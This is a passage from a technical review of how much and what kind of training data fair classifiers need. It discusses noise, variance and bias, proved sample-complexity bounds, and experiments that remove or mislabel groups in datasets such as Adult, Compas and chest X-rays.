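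Choosing clusters by hand can miss the people a classifier serves worst. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) automates the search by repeatedly splitting the test cases where the errors change most, for example at a certain age. In simulations with 500 test cases, the better version of the method detected a moderate difference 91% of the time when the smaller group had 100 members, but only 32% when it had 50. FairTree also labels each difference as bias or variance, but "variance" here means the spread of one classifier's errors within a group. That spread includes noise, so an engineer cannot tell from the label whether to collect more examples or more variables.

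### More columns as well as more rows

Collecting data on more people reduces the variance in a group's errors, but only more informative variables can reduce the noise. A dataset can therefore contain many examples of every combination of the recorded traits and still lack the information needed to judge some people accurately.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and 70 of them would do the job well. The best rule is to invite them all, and it is wrong about 30. Training on a million more applicants with the same columns would not reduce that error. Now suppose the employer adds a work test, which 65 of the 70 good applicants pass and 25 of the other 30 fail. Inviting only those who pass is wrong about 10 people. If records like these are more common in one group, the test also narrows the gap in error rates between groups.

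Adding more people to a dataset without recording more features about each one exposes more cases where people have the same features but different outcomes. *Data-IQ* (2022) enlarged a dataset step by step and found that the share of ambiguous cases rose for this reason. The paper describes this as a way more data can do harm, though the uncertainty about these people existed before the added data exposed it.

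Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested how missing values affect mitigation in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They estimated the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach for a given violation of equalized odds, assuming perfect knowledge of the population. On Adult and Compas, the best mitigation methods came close to this limit. The researchers then erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men in Adult and white defendants in Compas, and of 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants, and filled the blanks with the most common value. As the erasures increased, both the limit and the accuracy of a leading mitigation method fell. Mitigation could still reduce the gap in error rates between groups, but with a much greater loss of accuracy. The researchers had trained and tested on the same full dataset to rule out the effects of small samples, so the decline came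 from the missing information.

Credit scores are about 10% less predictive for the poorest fifth of Americans than for people with higher incomes, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. The economists Blattner and Nelson tried scoring models tuned to minority and low-income borrowers, but the scores barely became more accurate, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The main problem was that these borrowers had taken out few loans and held few credit cards, so their files contained little information, and fuller files would help more than a better model.

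Adding variables does not always narrow the gap in error between groups. When Chen and colleagues gave their book-review model more words, errors fell but the gap stayed. A new variable narrows the gap only if it is more informative about the group with the higher error. Measuring an existing variable better can also narrow the gap. Petersen and colleagues note that breast tissue obscures part of a chest X-ray, which may make some diseases harder to detect in women no matter how many women's X-rays the training data contains. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) offers a statistical test for unfairness in the process that generates the data, rather than chance differences in a small sample, and shows that the result depends on which variables are used.

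### When more rows fail or do harm

The method depends on trustworthy labels, and Chen and colleagues treat correcting biased labels as outside their scope. If clerks had randomly recorded the wrong outcome for 10% of one group, a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong about 10% of that group, and an engineer would mistake the clerks' errors for noise. Systematic errors are worse, and *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports experiments in which collecting more data with biased labels increased the bias. Engineers who relied on the gap in measured errors could even misidentify which group was disadvantaged.

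Adding records with guessed labels carries a similar risk. In *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) added unlabelled records and used a program to guess the labels. They reason that the extra records reduce variance but wrong guesses add noise, so the records help only if the reduction in variance is larger than the added noise. In their tests on health records and Titanic passengers, the gap between groups fell sharply with the first unlabelled records and then levelled off.

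Adding rows from only one group can also change bias, which the rule "more examples for variance" leaves out. An unusual name suggests a fake account in one culture but not in another. Suppose the data contains 90 fake accounts with unusual names from the majority and ten genuine ones from the minority, and no other feature distinguishes them. The classifier flags all 100, and would do so with any amount of data in the same proportions. If the company adds 100 genuine minority accounts with unusual names, the classifier flags none and misses the majority's 90 fake accounts. To get both groups right, the classifier needs a feature that separates them.

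When one model can suit both groups, data from either can help both. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves this for a shared linear model, although the same estimation error may hurt one group more than the other. When one group is much harder to learn, adding more of its data may not be enough to close the gap between groups. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) found that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers, and that a more complex model could help close the gap, as one would expect if the cause were statistical bias.

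Chen and colleagues also assumed that new rows come from the same population as the old ones, but a hospital that has used all its own records has to get more from other hospitals. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital's data lowered performance for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the researchers tested at that second hospital.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, data from any source improved overall accuracy but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". A test on 400 patients there would include only about 20 from that category, too few to measure accuracy reliably. Across the hospitals, though, neither the number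 nor the share of a group's patients in the added data reliably predicted whether that group would benefit. A better predictor was whether the added data brought the classifier's rate of positive predictions for the group closer to the true rate.

Tan and colleagues then combined data selection with calibration, a post-processing step that adjusts a classifier's scores to match observed frequencies. For patients recorded as "Other", adding data from the best hospital raised accuracy by 6.1 points on its own and by 8.7 with calibration. Adding data from the worst hospital lowered it by 3.4 points on its own and by 13.0 with calibration. They concluded that the combination generally works best. For Black patients, however, calibration reduced the gain from the best hospital from 4.2 points to 3.4 and increased the loss from the worst from 4.1 points to 5.9.

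## Proved lower limits on the data a fair classifier needs

A learning curve shows how one method improves with more data on one dataset, but a better method might need less data. Sample-complexity bounds are proved limits on how many examples learning takes. An upper bound is a sufficient number of examples, meaning that some method is sure to succeed with that many. A lower bound is a necessary number, because with fewer examples every method fails on at least one possible population. Researchers have proved both kinds of bound for classifiers that must serve several groups, and some have mistaken a sufficient number for a necessary one.

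### How the proofs work

Proving a lower limit on data requires a definition of successful learning. Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate, and δ the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leads to a higher error rate. Learning to this standard is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

The records of Blass's invented company listed three qualifications and sex. These four yes-or-no features make 16 combinations, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Suppose one of them is always right. A rule with an error rate above ε fits n random records with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one such rule fits all n records is below 65,536 × (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε and δ are both 5%, 275 records are enough to bring this chance below δ.

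That guarantee covers only the average error. To guarantee an error rate of 5% within a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the company needs 275 records from that group, which means about 5,500 randomly sampled records in total.

Proving that a number of records is necessary takes a different argument, one that applies to every method. Suppose a tenth of applicants share a combination of traits, and data on the other applicants doesn't show how to treat them. If the sample includes none of these people, every method has to guess, and a wrong guess produces an error rate of 10%. A sample of n records misses them all with probability 0.9ⁿ, and the guess is wrong half the time, so every method needs at least 22 records to reduce the risk of this error rate to 5%. The limit doesn't apply to a company that already knows how to treat these applicants, because it needs no records of them.

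Most types of classifier allow infinitely many rules, so researchers replace the number of rules with the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of cases to which the rules can assign every possible pattern of answers. For a linear rule, which adds up weighted features, d is roughly the number of features.

### Low error in every subgroup

Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, applied these ideas to subgroups. For a single classifier with an error rate below ε in each of k subgroups, they gave the total number of examples as

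m = O( (ln²k / ε) × [(d + k) ln(1/ε) + k ln(1/δ)] )

where O means "up to a constant factor" that the formula leaves open. They divided Adult, the income dataset, into Black and White men and women, so k = 4, and it had 108 features after conversion, so d = 108. With ε and δ at 5%, the expression comes to about 13,400, but the unknown constant could make the real figure much larger or smaller.

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) proved in *Collaborative PAC Learning* that the number of examples given by this formula is sufficient. Balashankar and Lees later called it a lower bound, but a smaller dataset may still be large enough.

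Balashankar and Lees also quoted a second formula:

m ≥ dk(1 − δ) / (4ε)

This result is a real lower bound on the number of examples needed before every rule that fits the data is accurate for every group. Meeting that condition is more demanding than learning one good classifier. With enough examples to meet it, underspecification would no longer be a danger, because it would not matter which of the fitting rules training returned.

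To prove it, Blum and colleagues imagined that each group contains d rare types of people, who together make up a share 2ε of the group. The correct answer is "no" for everyone, but the available rules include any that say "yes" to at most d types. If the sample contains fewer than d/2 of a group's rare types, some rule fits every record but is wrong about every missing type, which gives that group an error rate above ε. The sample must therefore include at least d/2 rare people from each group, which takes about d/(4ε) examples per group because rare people turn up at a rate of 2ε.

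For Adult, the formula gives 108(1 − δ)/ε, or 2,052 examples when ε and δ are both 5%. Balashankar and Lees printed 432(1 − δ)/ε, apparently because they forgot to divide by four. The same error affects their figure for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The corrected figure is 1,159, which is still more than the dataset contains. But this doesn't prove that German Credit is too small, because Blum and colleagues used a set of rules invented for their proof, whereas Balashankar and Lees used linear rules.

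Blum and colleagues also gave a method that avoids their own limit. It trains a series of classifiers, tests each one on every group, and draws the next examples from mixtures of groups chosen according to how many earlier classifiers did poorly on them. The number of classifiers is set in advance from the number of groups, k. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at least 60% of the classifiers work well for each group, so their majority vote also works well for every group, even though some rules that fit the data may not. Compared with learning for one group, the number of examples needed grows with ln²k, whereas learning for each group separately multiplies it by k.

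For the best possible method, they proved that some problems with k groups and a VC dimension of k require at least

3k × ln(9k / (10δ)) / (20ε)

examples on average. With ε and δ at 5%, that is 51 examples for four groups and about 2,250 for a hundred, so the number per group rises from 13 to 22. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced the extra cost from ln²k to ln k and showed that, unless the groups are very numerous relative to the VC dimension, no method can do fundamentally better.

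These proofs assume the learner can choose which group to sample next. An employer usually has only the records its past applicants left, so it needs more records in total when a group is small. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studied how many random records a classifier needs to do nearly as well in every group as the best rule for that group. If each person belongs to a limited number of groups that the engineers can list, a sufficient number of records grows as 1/p, where p is the share of the smallest group, which amounts to a fixed number of people from that group. For richer collections of overlapping groups, the number Okoroafor proves sufficient grows as 1/p². For a group that makes up 5% of the population, these factors are 20 and 400.

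The amount of data needed also depends on the difficulty of the task. According to *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026), when some available rule is perfectly correct in each group, a group's error falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of examples from that group. Otherwise, the excess error falls only as 1/√N.

Balashankar and Lees also ranked subgroups by how many examples each would need for similar people to receive similar scores. Black men in the Adult dataset needed the most, but it had only 2,616 of them, compared with 19,174 White men, who ranked third out of four. German Credit contained no single women, so nothing in the dataset could confirm that a model suited them. A rule learned from single men and married women might still happen to do so, and Balashankar and Lees therefore went too far in calling it obvious that no model could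 be fully fair.

### Group shares and the parity gap

A classifier can have equal invitation rates on its training data and unequal ones in use. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) calls this "fairness overfitting". Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, calculated how many records are enough to keep it small. If p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares, the expected difference between the measured and the true gap is at most t when

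n ≥ (κ + ln 2) / (2t²) × (1/p₀ + 1/p₁)²

Here κ is an upper limit on how much information the trained classifier carries about its training records. It is zero for a classifier fixed before anyone saw the data and large for one that memorises those records.

The last factor is (2 + 2)² = 16 for two equal groups. For groups of 5% and 95% it is (20 + 1.05)² ≈ 443, about 28 times as large. With κ = 0 and t = 5 percentage points, the sufficient number of records rises from about 2,200 to about 61,400. Most of the additional records come from the larger group, while the number from the smaller group rises only from about 1,100 to 3,100.

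This number of records is sufficient, but it is far more than a classifier fixed in advance needs. If both groups have the same invitation rate, the variance of the measured gap is proportional to 1/p₀ + 1/p₁, not its square, so going from equal groups to a 5%/95% split multiplies the records needed for the same precision by about five, not 28. The square comes from a step in the proof that uses the largest value each weighted decision could take instead of its typical variation. Zamani and colleagues caution that when their general bounds on prediction error stay large, no conclusion follows about any particular method.

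### Which fairness measure needs the most data

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, compared fairness measures by the amount of data their method needs. FaiREE is a post-processing method that takes any classifier's scores and chooses a cut-off for each group. It guarantees that the gap between groups stays below a limit α with probability 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the data. For demographic parity, it is enough that each group has at least

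log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

members in the data. Equal opportunity requires that many qualified people in each group, because it compares true positive rates. Equalized odds requires enough qualified and enough unqualified people in both groups, and replaces δ/2 with δ/4 because there are four ways to fail. With α and δ at 5%, the numbers are:

| Measure | People counted | Minimum per group |
|---|---|---|
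| Demographic parity | All members | 72 |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified members | 72 |
| Equal false positive rates | Unqualified members | 72 |
| Equalized odds | Qualified and unqualified members | 86 of each |

Demographic parity therefore needs the least data and equalized odds the most. The difference can be much greater than in the table. If only a tenth of a group is qualified, the group needs about 720 members to include 72 qualified ones, and about 860 to include 86. Equal accuracy, which Li and colleagues also considered, needs about as much data as equalized odds, but the exact number depends on how many people in each group are qualified.

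These minimums are small because they guarantee only that a classifier is fair, not that it is useful. Suppose the company sets each group's cut-off at the highest score among the 72 people it has seen from that group. The chance that more than 5% of the whole group would score above the cut-off is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%. So with a probability of at least 95%, the company will invite no more than 5% of either group, and their invitation rates will differ by no more than five percentage points, but it will also reject nearly everyone. A company that rejected everyone would satisfy all the measures in the table exactly, without needing any data.

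More data gives FaiREE more cut-offs to choose from, and it picks the ones with the fewest estimated errors. In a test with 1,000 artificial records and a limit of 8 percentage points on the equal opportunity gap, its average gap was 2.8 points, compared with 11.7 for an earlier method whose guarantee assumes unlimited data. FaiREE was less accurate, at 62.1% compared with 66.3%. Tightening the limit can reduce accuracy much further. On the Adult dataset, FaiREE's accuracy was 84.5% when both equalized-odds gaps were limited to 10 points, but 51.2% when they were limited to 7.

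A meaningful minimum for the amount of data must therefore cover accuracy as well as fairness. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved a lower bound on the error of classifiers that must keep the demographic parity gap within a limit. The company has to estimate both the applicants' chances of success and the cut-offs that equalize invitation rates from a finite sample, and the harder task determines the bound. If estimating the cut-offs is easier, fairness adds little to the amount of data needed.

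A fair classifier may be harder to learn when it can't use the protected attribute when making a decision, as the law often requires. It then has to infer from other features which group each person probably belongs to. Hou and Zhang (2024) found in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* that when this inference is poor and the fairness limit is very strict, the classifier may be unable to make useful predictions.

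### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than (2026) claims more broadly in *No-Free-Fairness* that unfairness can arise from the task, from finite data or from the choice of model, even when nothing is wrong with the data. These three causes correspond to noise, variance and bias in the previous section.

Than measures unfairness with a ratio. If a_b is the error rate in group b and a_rest is the error rate among everyone else, then

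r = a_rest / a_b

and r = 1 means parity. Than prefers this to a difference because error rates of 2% and 1% differ by the same amount as 51% and 50%, yet only in the first case does one group suffer twice as many errors.

The theorem about the task assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors in group b, at a rate a*. Every rule's overall error is then at least r × a*, or r × a* × (1 − p) if r is above 1, where p is the group's share. A rule with parity must have an overall error of at least a*, which is close to what Chen, Johansson and Sontag had proved about noise. Than concludes that any rule is "either bad or unfair", but that doesn't follow if both groups have the same unavoidable error, because the best rule then has both the lowest possible error and parity.

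The theorem about models has the same formula, except that a* is now the lowest error in group b that the chosen type of model can achieve. A more flexible model can lower a*, but more data cannot.

The theorem about finite data is the most relevant to small datasets. It assumes that a perfect rule exists and that the records contain no errors. To avoid dividing by zero, Than replaces the ratio's denominator with a small constant c whenever a_b is below c. The theorem states that for every learning method and every sample size n, there is a population for which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

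In the proof, everyone in group b has the same label. Everyone else is divided into at least 2n equally common types, and a coin toss decides each type's label. A sample of n people can include at most half of these types. For the rest, any method can only guess and is wrong half the time, so the error rate outside group b is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The denominator of the ratio is never above 1, so the ratio is also at least 1/4.

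But a lower bound of 1/4 does not exclude parity, which is a ratio of 1. A classifier that tosses a coin for every applicant has an error rate of 50% in both groups. As long as c is no more than 1/2, its ratio is 1, so it satisfies the theorem and is perfectly fair by this measure. To prove that unfairness is unavoidable, Than would have to show that the ratio must differ from 1 by some minimum amount.

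A sensible method would treat the two groups unequally in this population, because it would quickly learn the single label in group b and keep making errors on the other group. The other group would be served worse whatever its size, even if it made up 95% of the population. Than attributes the result to the difficulty of learning about small groups, but in the proof one group is hard to learn because it contains many unrelated types, not because it is small.

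The population used in the proof also changes with the sample size. For 1,000 records, it must have at least 2,000 types. If the company collected 20,000 records from a population that still had 2,000 types, it would see nearly all the types. With group b at 5% of the population, a method that remembered each type's label would then have an expected error below 0.01% outside group b. The theorem still holds for 20,000 records, but only for a different population with at least 40,000 types.

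Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but the exponential figure is not due to fairness. Than lets c shrink slowly as n grows, for example as 1/ln n, and shows that the worst-case overall error is at least c(1 − p)/4. Getting the error below a small number ν would then take a sample that grows exponentially in 1/ν. But the same proof gives a stronger bound of (1 − p)/4, without c, which no amount of data reduces. Both bounds apply to every method, including those that ignore fairness, because c is part of the standard used to judge the classifier and doesn't constrain the classifier itself.

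The finite-data proof establishes that no method can guarantee a low error on every possible population, which is a version of the "no free lunch" result that Blass cited. Than warns against concluding from the theorems that fairness efforts are futile, and recommends better features, more examples of subgroups and more flexible models.

### From the worst case to a given case

The lower bounds are for the worst possible population, and the population an employer actually faces may require less data. In Than's proof, knowing the right decision for one type of applicant reveals nothing about any other type. In real hiring, similar applicants often deserve similar decisions, and an employer who can rely on this can use existing records to learn about people missing from them.

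That assumption can fail for a minority even when it holds for most people, as the example of unusual names and fake accounts showed. A vendor therefore cannot truthfully promise that its method will be both accurate and fair on any data. It has to state what it assumes about the people missing from the data, and somebody has to check that assumption. But a critic can't show that a classifier discriminates just by showing that it was trained on fewer examples than one of these formulas gives. If the formula is an upper bound, fewer examples may be enough. If it is a lower bound, the population for which it was proved may be very different from the employer's applicants.

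The proofs support Blass's premise that fitting the available data guarantees nothing about people missing from that data. They do not support the conclusion that mitigation must fail, because a fairness constraint can add an assumption that is not in the data. Researchers have proved that such a constraint recovers the correct classification rule under certain assumptions about how past decisions distorted the labels.

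## Experiments that change which groups are in the training data

Researchers measure the effect of a group's absence in real datasets, rather than in the worst case, by training the same classifier several times with more or fewer of the group's members in the training data. They test every version on the same people. In some experiments, accuracy for a group fell steeply when the training data had none of its members, while in others removing an entire group changed almost nothing.

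### A scaling law for groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, kept the size of the training set fixed in five datasets and varied the subgroup allocation from no members of a group to nothing else. They then varied the size as well, and fitted a curve to each group's loss, which is its error rate or a similar measure:

loss(g) ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the number from all groups together. Examples from any group reduce the part of the loss that depends on n, but only examples from group g reduce the part that depends on n_g. Chen and colleagues' learning curves had no term with n. As before, δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The constants σ and τ set the size of the two terms that shrink with more data, and p and q set how fast they shrink.

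Training examples from inside and outside a group can both help a model make predictions for that group. For example, suppose pay rises with experience at the same rate in two groups but starts at a different level in each. Examples from both groups help to estimate the rate, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its starting level.

For a numerical illustration, let σ² and τ² be 2, p and q be 0.5, and δ be 0.05. With 10,000 examples, 400 of them from the group, its loss is

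2/√400 + 2/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.17

The loss falls to 0.12 if the company replaces 1,200 of the other examples with examples from the group, but only to 0.16 if it instead adds 30,000 examples from other groups.

The formula also implies that a company interested only in its average error should oversample small groups. A group's best share of the training data is proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p + 1)). If p is 0.5 and two groups differ only in size, the group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data.

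The fitted curves differed greatly between datasets. One task was to sort pictures into things that travel by air and things that travel by land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. Increasing the number of animal pictures from 500 to 5,000, without changing the total, lowers the fitted error for animals from about 20% to 7%. The same increase for women in Adult, the income dataset, lowers their fitted error by about 0.02 percentage points. This is probably because a network learns little about birds and horses from pictures of planes and cars, while education and working hours help predict income for both sexes. In a dataset of skin lesions, classification of patients aged 55 and over improved only with images of their own age group, while classification of younger patients improved with images of either age group.

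These estimates are fragile, because very different constants can fit the same results. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used the fitted curves to choose the best mix of two genres for a larger dataset. For a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across the samples. On average, the recommended mixes still gave a lower loss for the worse-served genre than equal shares or population shares did.

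The formula also cannot account for extra data that makes a classifier worse. The skin-lesion images came from several studies, and the largest contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving that study out improved the classifier's performance on images from the other studies. Rolf and colleagues also fitted the curves only to groups with a minimum number of examples (50 in Adult), so the curves do not predict what happens when a group is missing altogether.

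### Removing a group or mislabelling it

Ceccon and colleagues removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data, using eight pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute. They left the test sets unaltered so that they could measure how the classifier treated that group, and they repeated each experiment ten times. In separate experiments, they kept all the records but changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative to simulate label bias.

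The table gives the equal opportunity gap in the advantaged group's favour. The classifier is a neural network for the two image datasets at the bottom and a logistic regression for the rest. A dagger marks a statistically significant change from the original data. The last column gives the strength of proxies, from 0.5 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Strength of proxies |
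|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21† | 0.21† | 0.55† | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29† | 0.43† | 0.63† | 0.99 |
| Compas, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67† | 0.98 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25† | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06† | 0.09† | 0.48† | 1.00 |
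| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16† | 0.28† | 0.89 |

(Crime concerns violent crime rates in American communities, Folktables uses census records to predict employment, and Fitzpatrick17k contains photographs of skin conditions.)

Removing the group widened the gap significantly for only two of the eight pairs. In Adult, nearly all of the harm came from removing the last 20% of women. With 80% removed, well over a thousand women remained in the training data, and the gap was 0.09, almost the same as with all of them present. This favours coverage over representative sampling, because a modest number of women was enough even though their share of the data was far too low to be representative. In the chest X-rays, women supplied 46% of the data, so removing them nearly halved the training set, and its smaller size may have caused some of the harm.

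Removing unmarried people from the Adult training data narrowed the gap. With a random forest instead of logistic regression, removal reduced the gap from 0.31 to 0.16 and raised the true positive rate of unmarried people from 35% to 51%. Only 7% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. A classifier trained on both groups can therefore learn to give low scores to anyone who resembles an unmarried person, a pattern it cannot learn from married people alone.

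Some of the null results are weak evidence. For example, the German Credit test set contains only about 11 young people with good credit, too few to measure their true positive rate reliably. Whether an effect appears can also depend on the measure. Removing people with dark skin from the training data did not significantly change the equal opportunity gap between skin types, but it significantly widened the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates).

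Wrong labels did more damage. Flipping a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels widened the gap significantly for four pairs. In Adult, a classifier trained on thousands of women, with a fifth of the high earners among them mislabelled, had the same gap as one trained on no women.

Proxies determine which groups are harmed by wrong labels. If other features reveal a person's sex, the classifier can learn that women rarely have a positive label while continuing to treat men as before. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped every woman's positive labels in the chest X-rays, the true positive rate fell from 44% to 3% for women but rose slightly for men. In Compas, where the proxies are weak, the flipped labels harmed both groups. A positive label in Compas means that a defendant did not reoffend, and flipping all of Black defendants' positive labels cut the true positive rate from 68%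 to 7% for them and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap between the groups hardly changed, but the classifier became almost useless for both. In Adult, removing the strongest proxies one at a time made the gap less sensitive to flipped labels.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this with a standard identity. If y is the label, x the image and a the group, then

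p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. When the image reveals the group, one of the p(a | x) is close to 1 and the model can use a separate rule for each group. When it doesn't, everyone gets the same weighted mixture of the groups' rules. Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and an attribute, and mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Where a program could predict the group with a score below 0.9, on the same scale as in the table, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify. Both groups lost accuracy when the attribute was sex in one set of chest X-rays, perhaps because the model had learned separate rules and so had fewer examples for each.

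Adding badly labelled data from the disadvantaged group often failed to narrow the gap, but there is only weak evidence that it widened it. With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, Ceccon and colleagues found a smaller gap for six of the eight pairs when they left the disadvantaged group out entirely. For five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across the runs. The sixth was marital status, where leaving the group out had helped even with the original labels.

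Bad labels can also cause harm after training, when engineers choose the score above which a case counts as positive. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes networks that classified breast density in mammograms. The mislabelled group was the majority, and its members could be identified from the images. The group's true positive rate was 90% when the researchers set the threshold with correctly labelled images, and 52% when they used mislabelled ones. A small, carefully labelled set of images can therefore be useful for setting the threshold, even if it isn't used for training.

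### What the removal experiments leave out

Ceccon and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations with little well-labelled data on a disadvantaged group use it for testing, because adding it to the training data often brings little benefit. They also warn against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion.

The proposed Data Bias Profile consists of three numbers meant to help engineers identify the defect in a dataset. The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. The strength of proxies is the quantity in the last column of the table. The separation difference compares how well a trained classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones within each group and across groups, because systematic mislabelling of one group makes its cases harder to rank.

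Engineers can calculate all three numbers without a clean test set. When Ceccon and colleagues added one defect at a time, the matching number generally rose and the other two stayed fairly level, although on Compas the separation difference barely changed when they flipped labels. The profile also correctly indicated that removing the strongest proxy would narrow the gap for marital status in Adult but not for ethnicity in Folktables. Comparing group sizes alone would have been misleading, because the representation difference is 0.78 in Folktables but only 0.36 for sex in Adult, where the gap was larger.

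The profile has no thresholds, so it can rank datasets but can't certify one. It also can't distinguish biased labels from a real difference between groups. The experiments have the same limit, because an "unaltered" test set is a random sample of the original dataset and keeps any label bias it had.

These results bear less directly on Blass's argument than they may seem to. Blass's table of seven job candidates includes women, all of whom the company rejected, so a classifier could learn to reject women. Removing every woman from the table would also remove that pattern. In the version of Adult most like this table, every high-earning woman is labelled a low earner, and the gap reached 0.55. The comparison is loose, because flipping labels creates false records and Blass's candidates were all correctly labelled. Still, it suggests that a dataset containing only unsuccessful women can be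 more dangerous than one with no women at all.

### Conflicting results from medical images

The best-known disagreement about balancing groups in training data comes from studies of chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 diseases in the NIH images, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. Each training set had the same number of images, and the male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each network ranked patients with a disease above patients without it.

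Networks trained on only one sex did consistently worse on the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with balanced data. Networks trained on balanced data did not do measurably worse on either sex than networks trained on that sex alone. The pattern also appeared in a second dataset, CheXpert, and with two other types of network. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that regulators should include explicit recommendations on gender balance.

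In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because some patients had up to 184 images and could dominate the training. They also found that the mix of men and women affected how well the networks performed on each sex, strongly for some diseases. But the mix often did not determine which sex they performed better on. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, networks trained and tested on the NIH data did better on men at every ratio, even when trained only on women, while networks trained and tested on CheXpert did better on women.

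The reversal makes anatomy an unlikely main cause. Petersen and colleagues had suspected breast tissue, but cropping out the lower two fifths of every image to remove it did not close the gap. Networks trained on either dataset showed a large gap for pneumothorax only when Weng and colleagues tested them on NIH images. The gap therefore seems to come from the NIH test images or their labels, in which case no change to the training data would remove it.

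One possible explanation is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that networks were more likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients without a drain, and performed worse on healthy lungs in patients with one. If more of one sex's collapsed-lung cases in a dataset already had drains, a network would appear to diagnose that sex better. Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Programs extracted the labels from doctors' reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs that many images labeled "no finding" did show disease.

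Larrazabal and Weng were partly answering different questions: whether a group's own images improve its diagnoses, and whether they make its diagnoses as good as another group's. Ceccon and colleagues also used the NIH images and found that removing women from the training data cut the true positive rate for women from 44% to 39%, a change in the same direction as Larrazabal's result. The drop looks minor mainly because it appears next to the damage from flipped labels.

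Without an experiment, comparing a classifier's performance across groups can't show whether it does worse on a group because that group is rare in the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one network performed best on patients aged 40 to 64 in three datasets, and worse on younger and older patients, who were rarer in the training data. Their rarity could explain the gap, but the same gap could appear if very young and very old patients were harder to diagnose.

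Matching the training data to the patient does not always help. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline structures in brain scans, each trained on people of a single race and sex. For one structure, a model trained on white women performed best on Black women, and models trained on Black subjects ranked last on every measure. Enlarging a balanced training set from 30 people to 120 halved the disparity for that structure, from 0.02 to 0.01.

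### When a group's absence matters

The experiments so far differ in their tasks, models and measures, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a common cause by comparing many attributes within the same datasets. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments that might be toxic, and images of handwritten digits. For each attribute, they first trained a network on a random part of the data. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on smaller datasets in which a subgroup's share took 11 values from 0% to 100%. These datasets were all the same size, so adding examples from one group meant removing examples from another.

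The effect of changing each group's share of the training data varied widely between models. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it was fine-tuned only on them or without them. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

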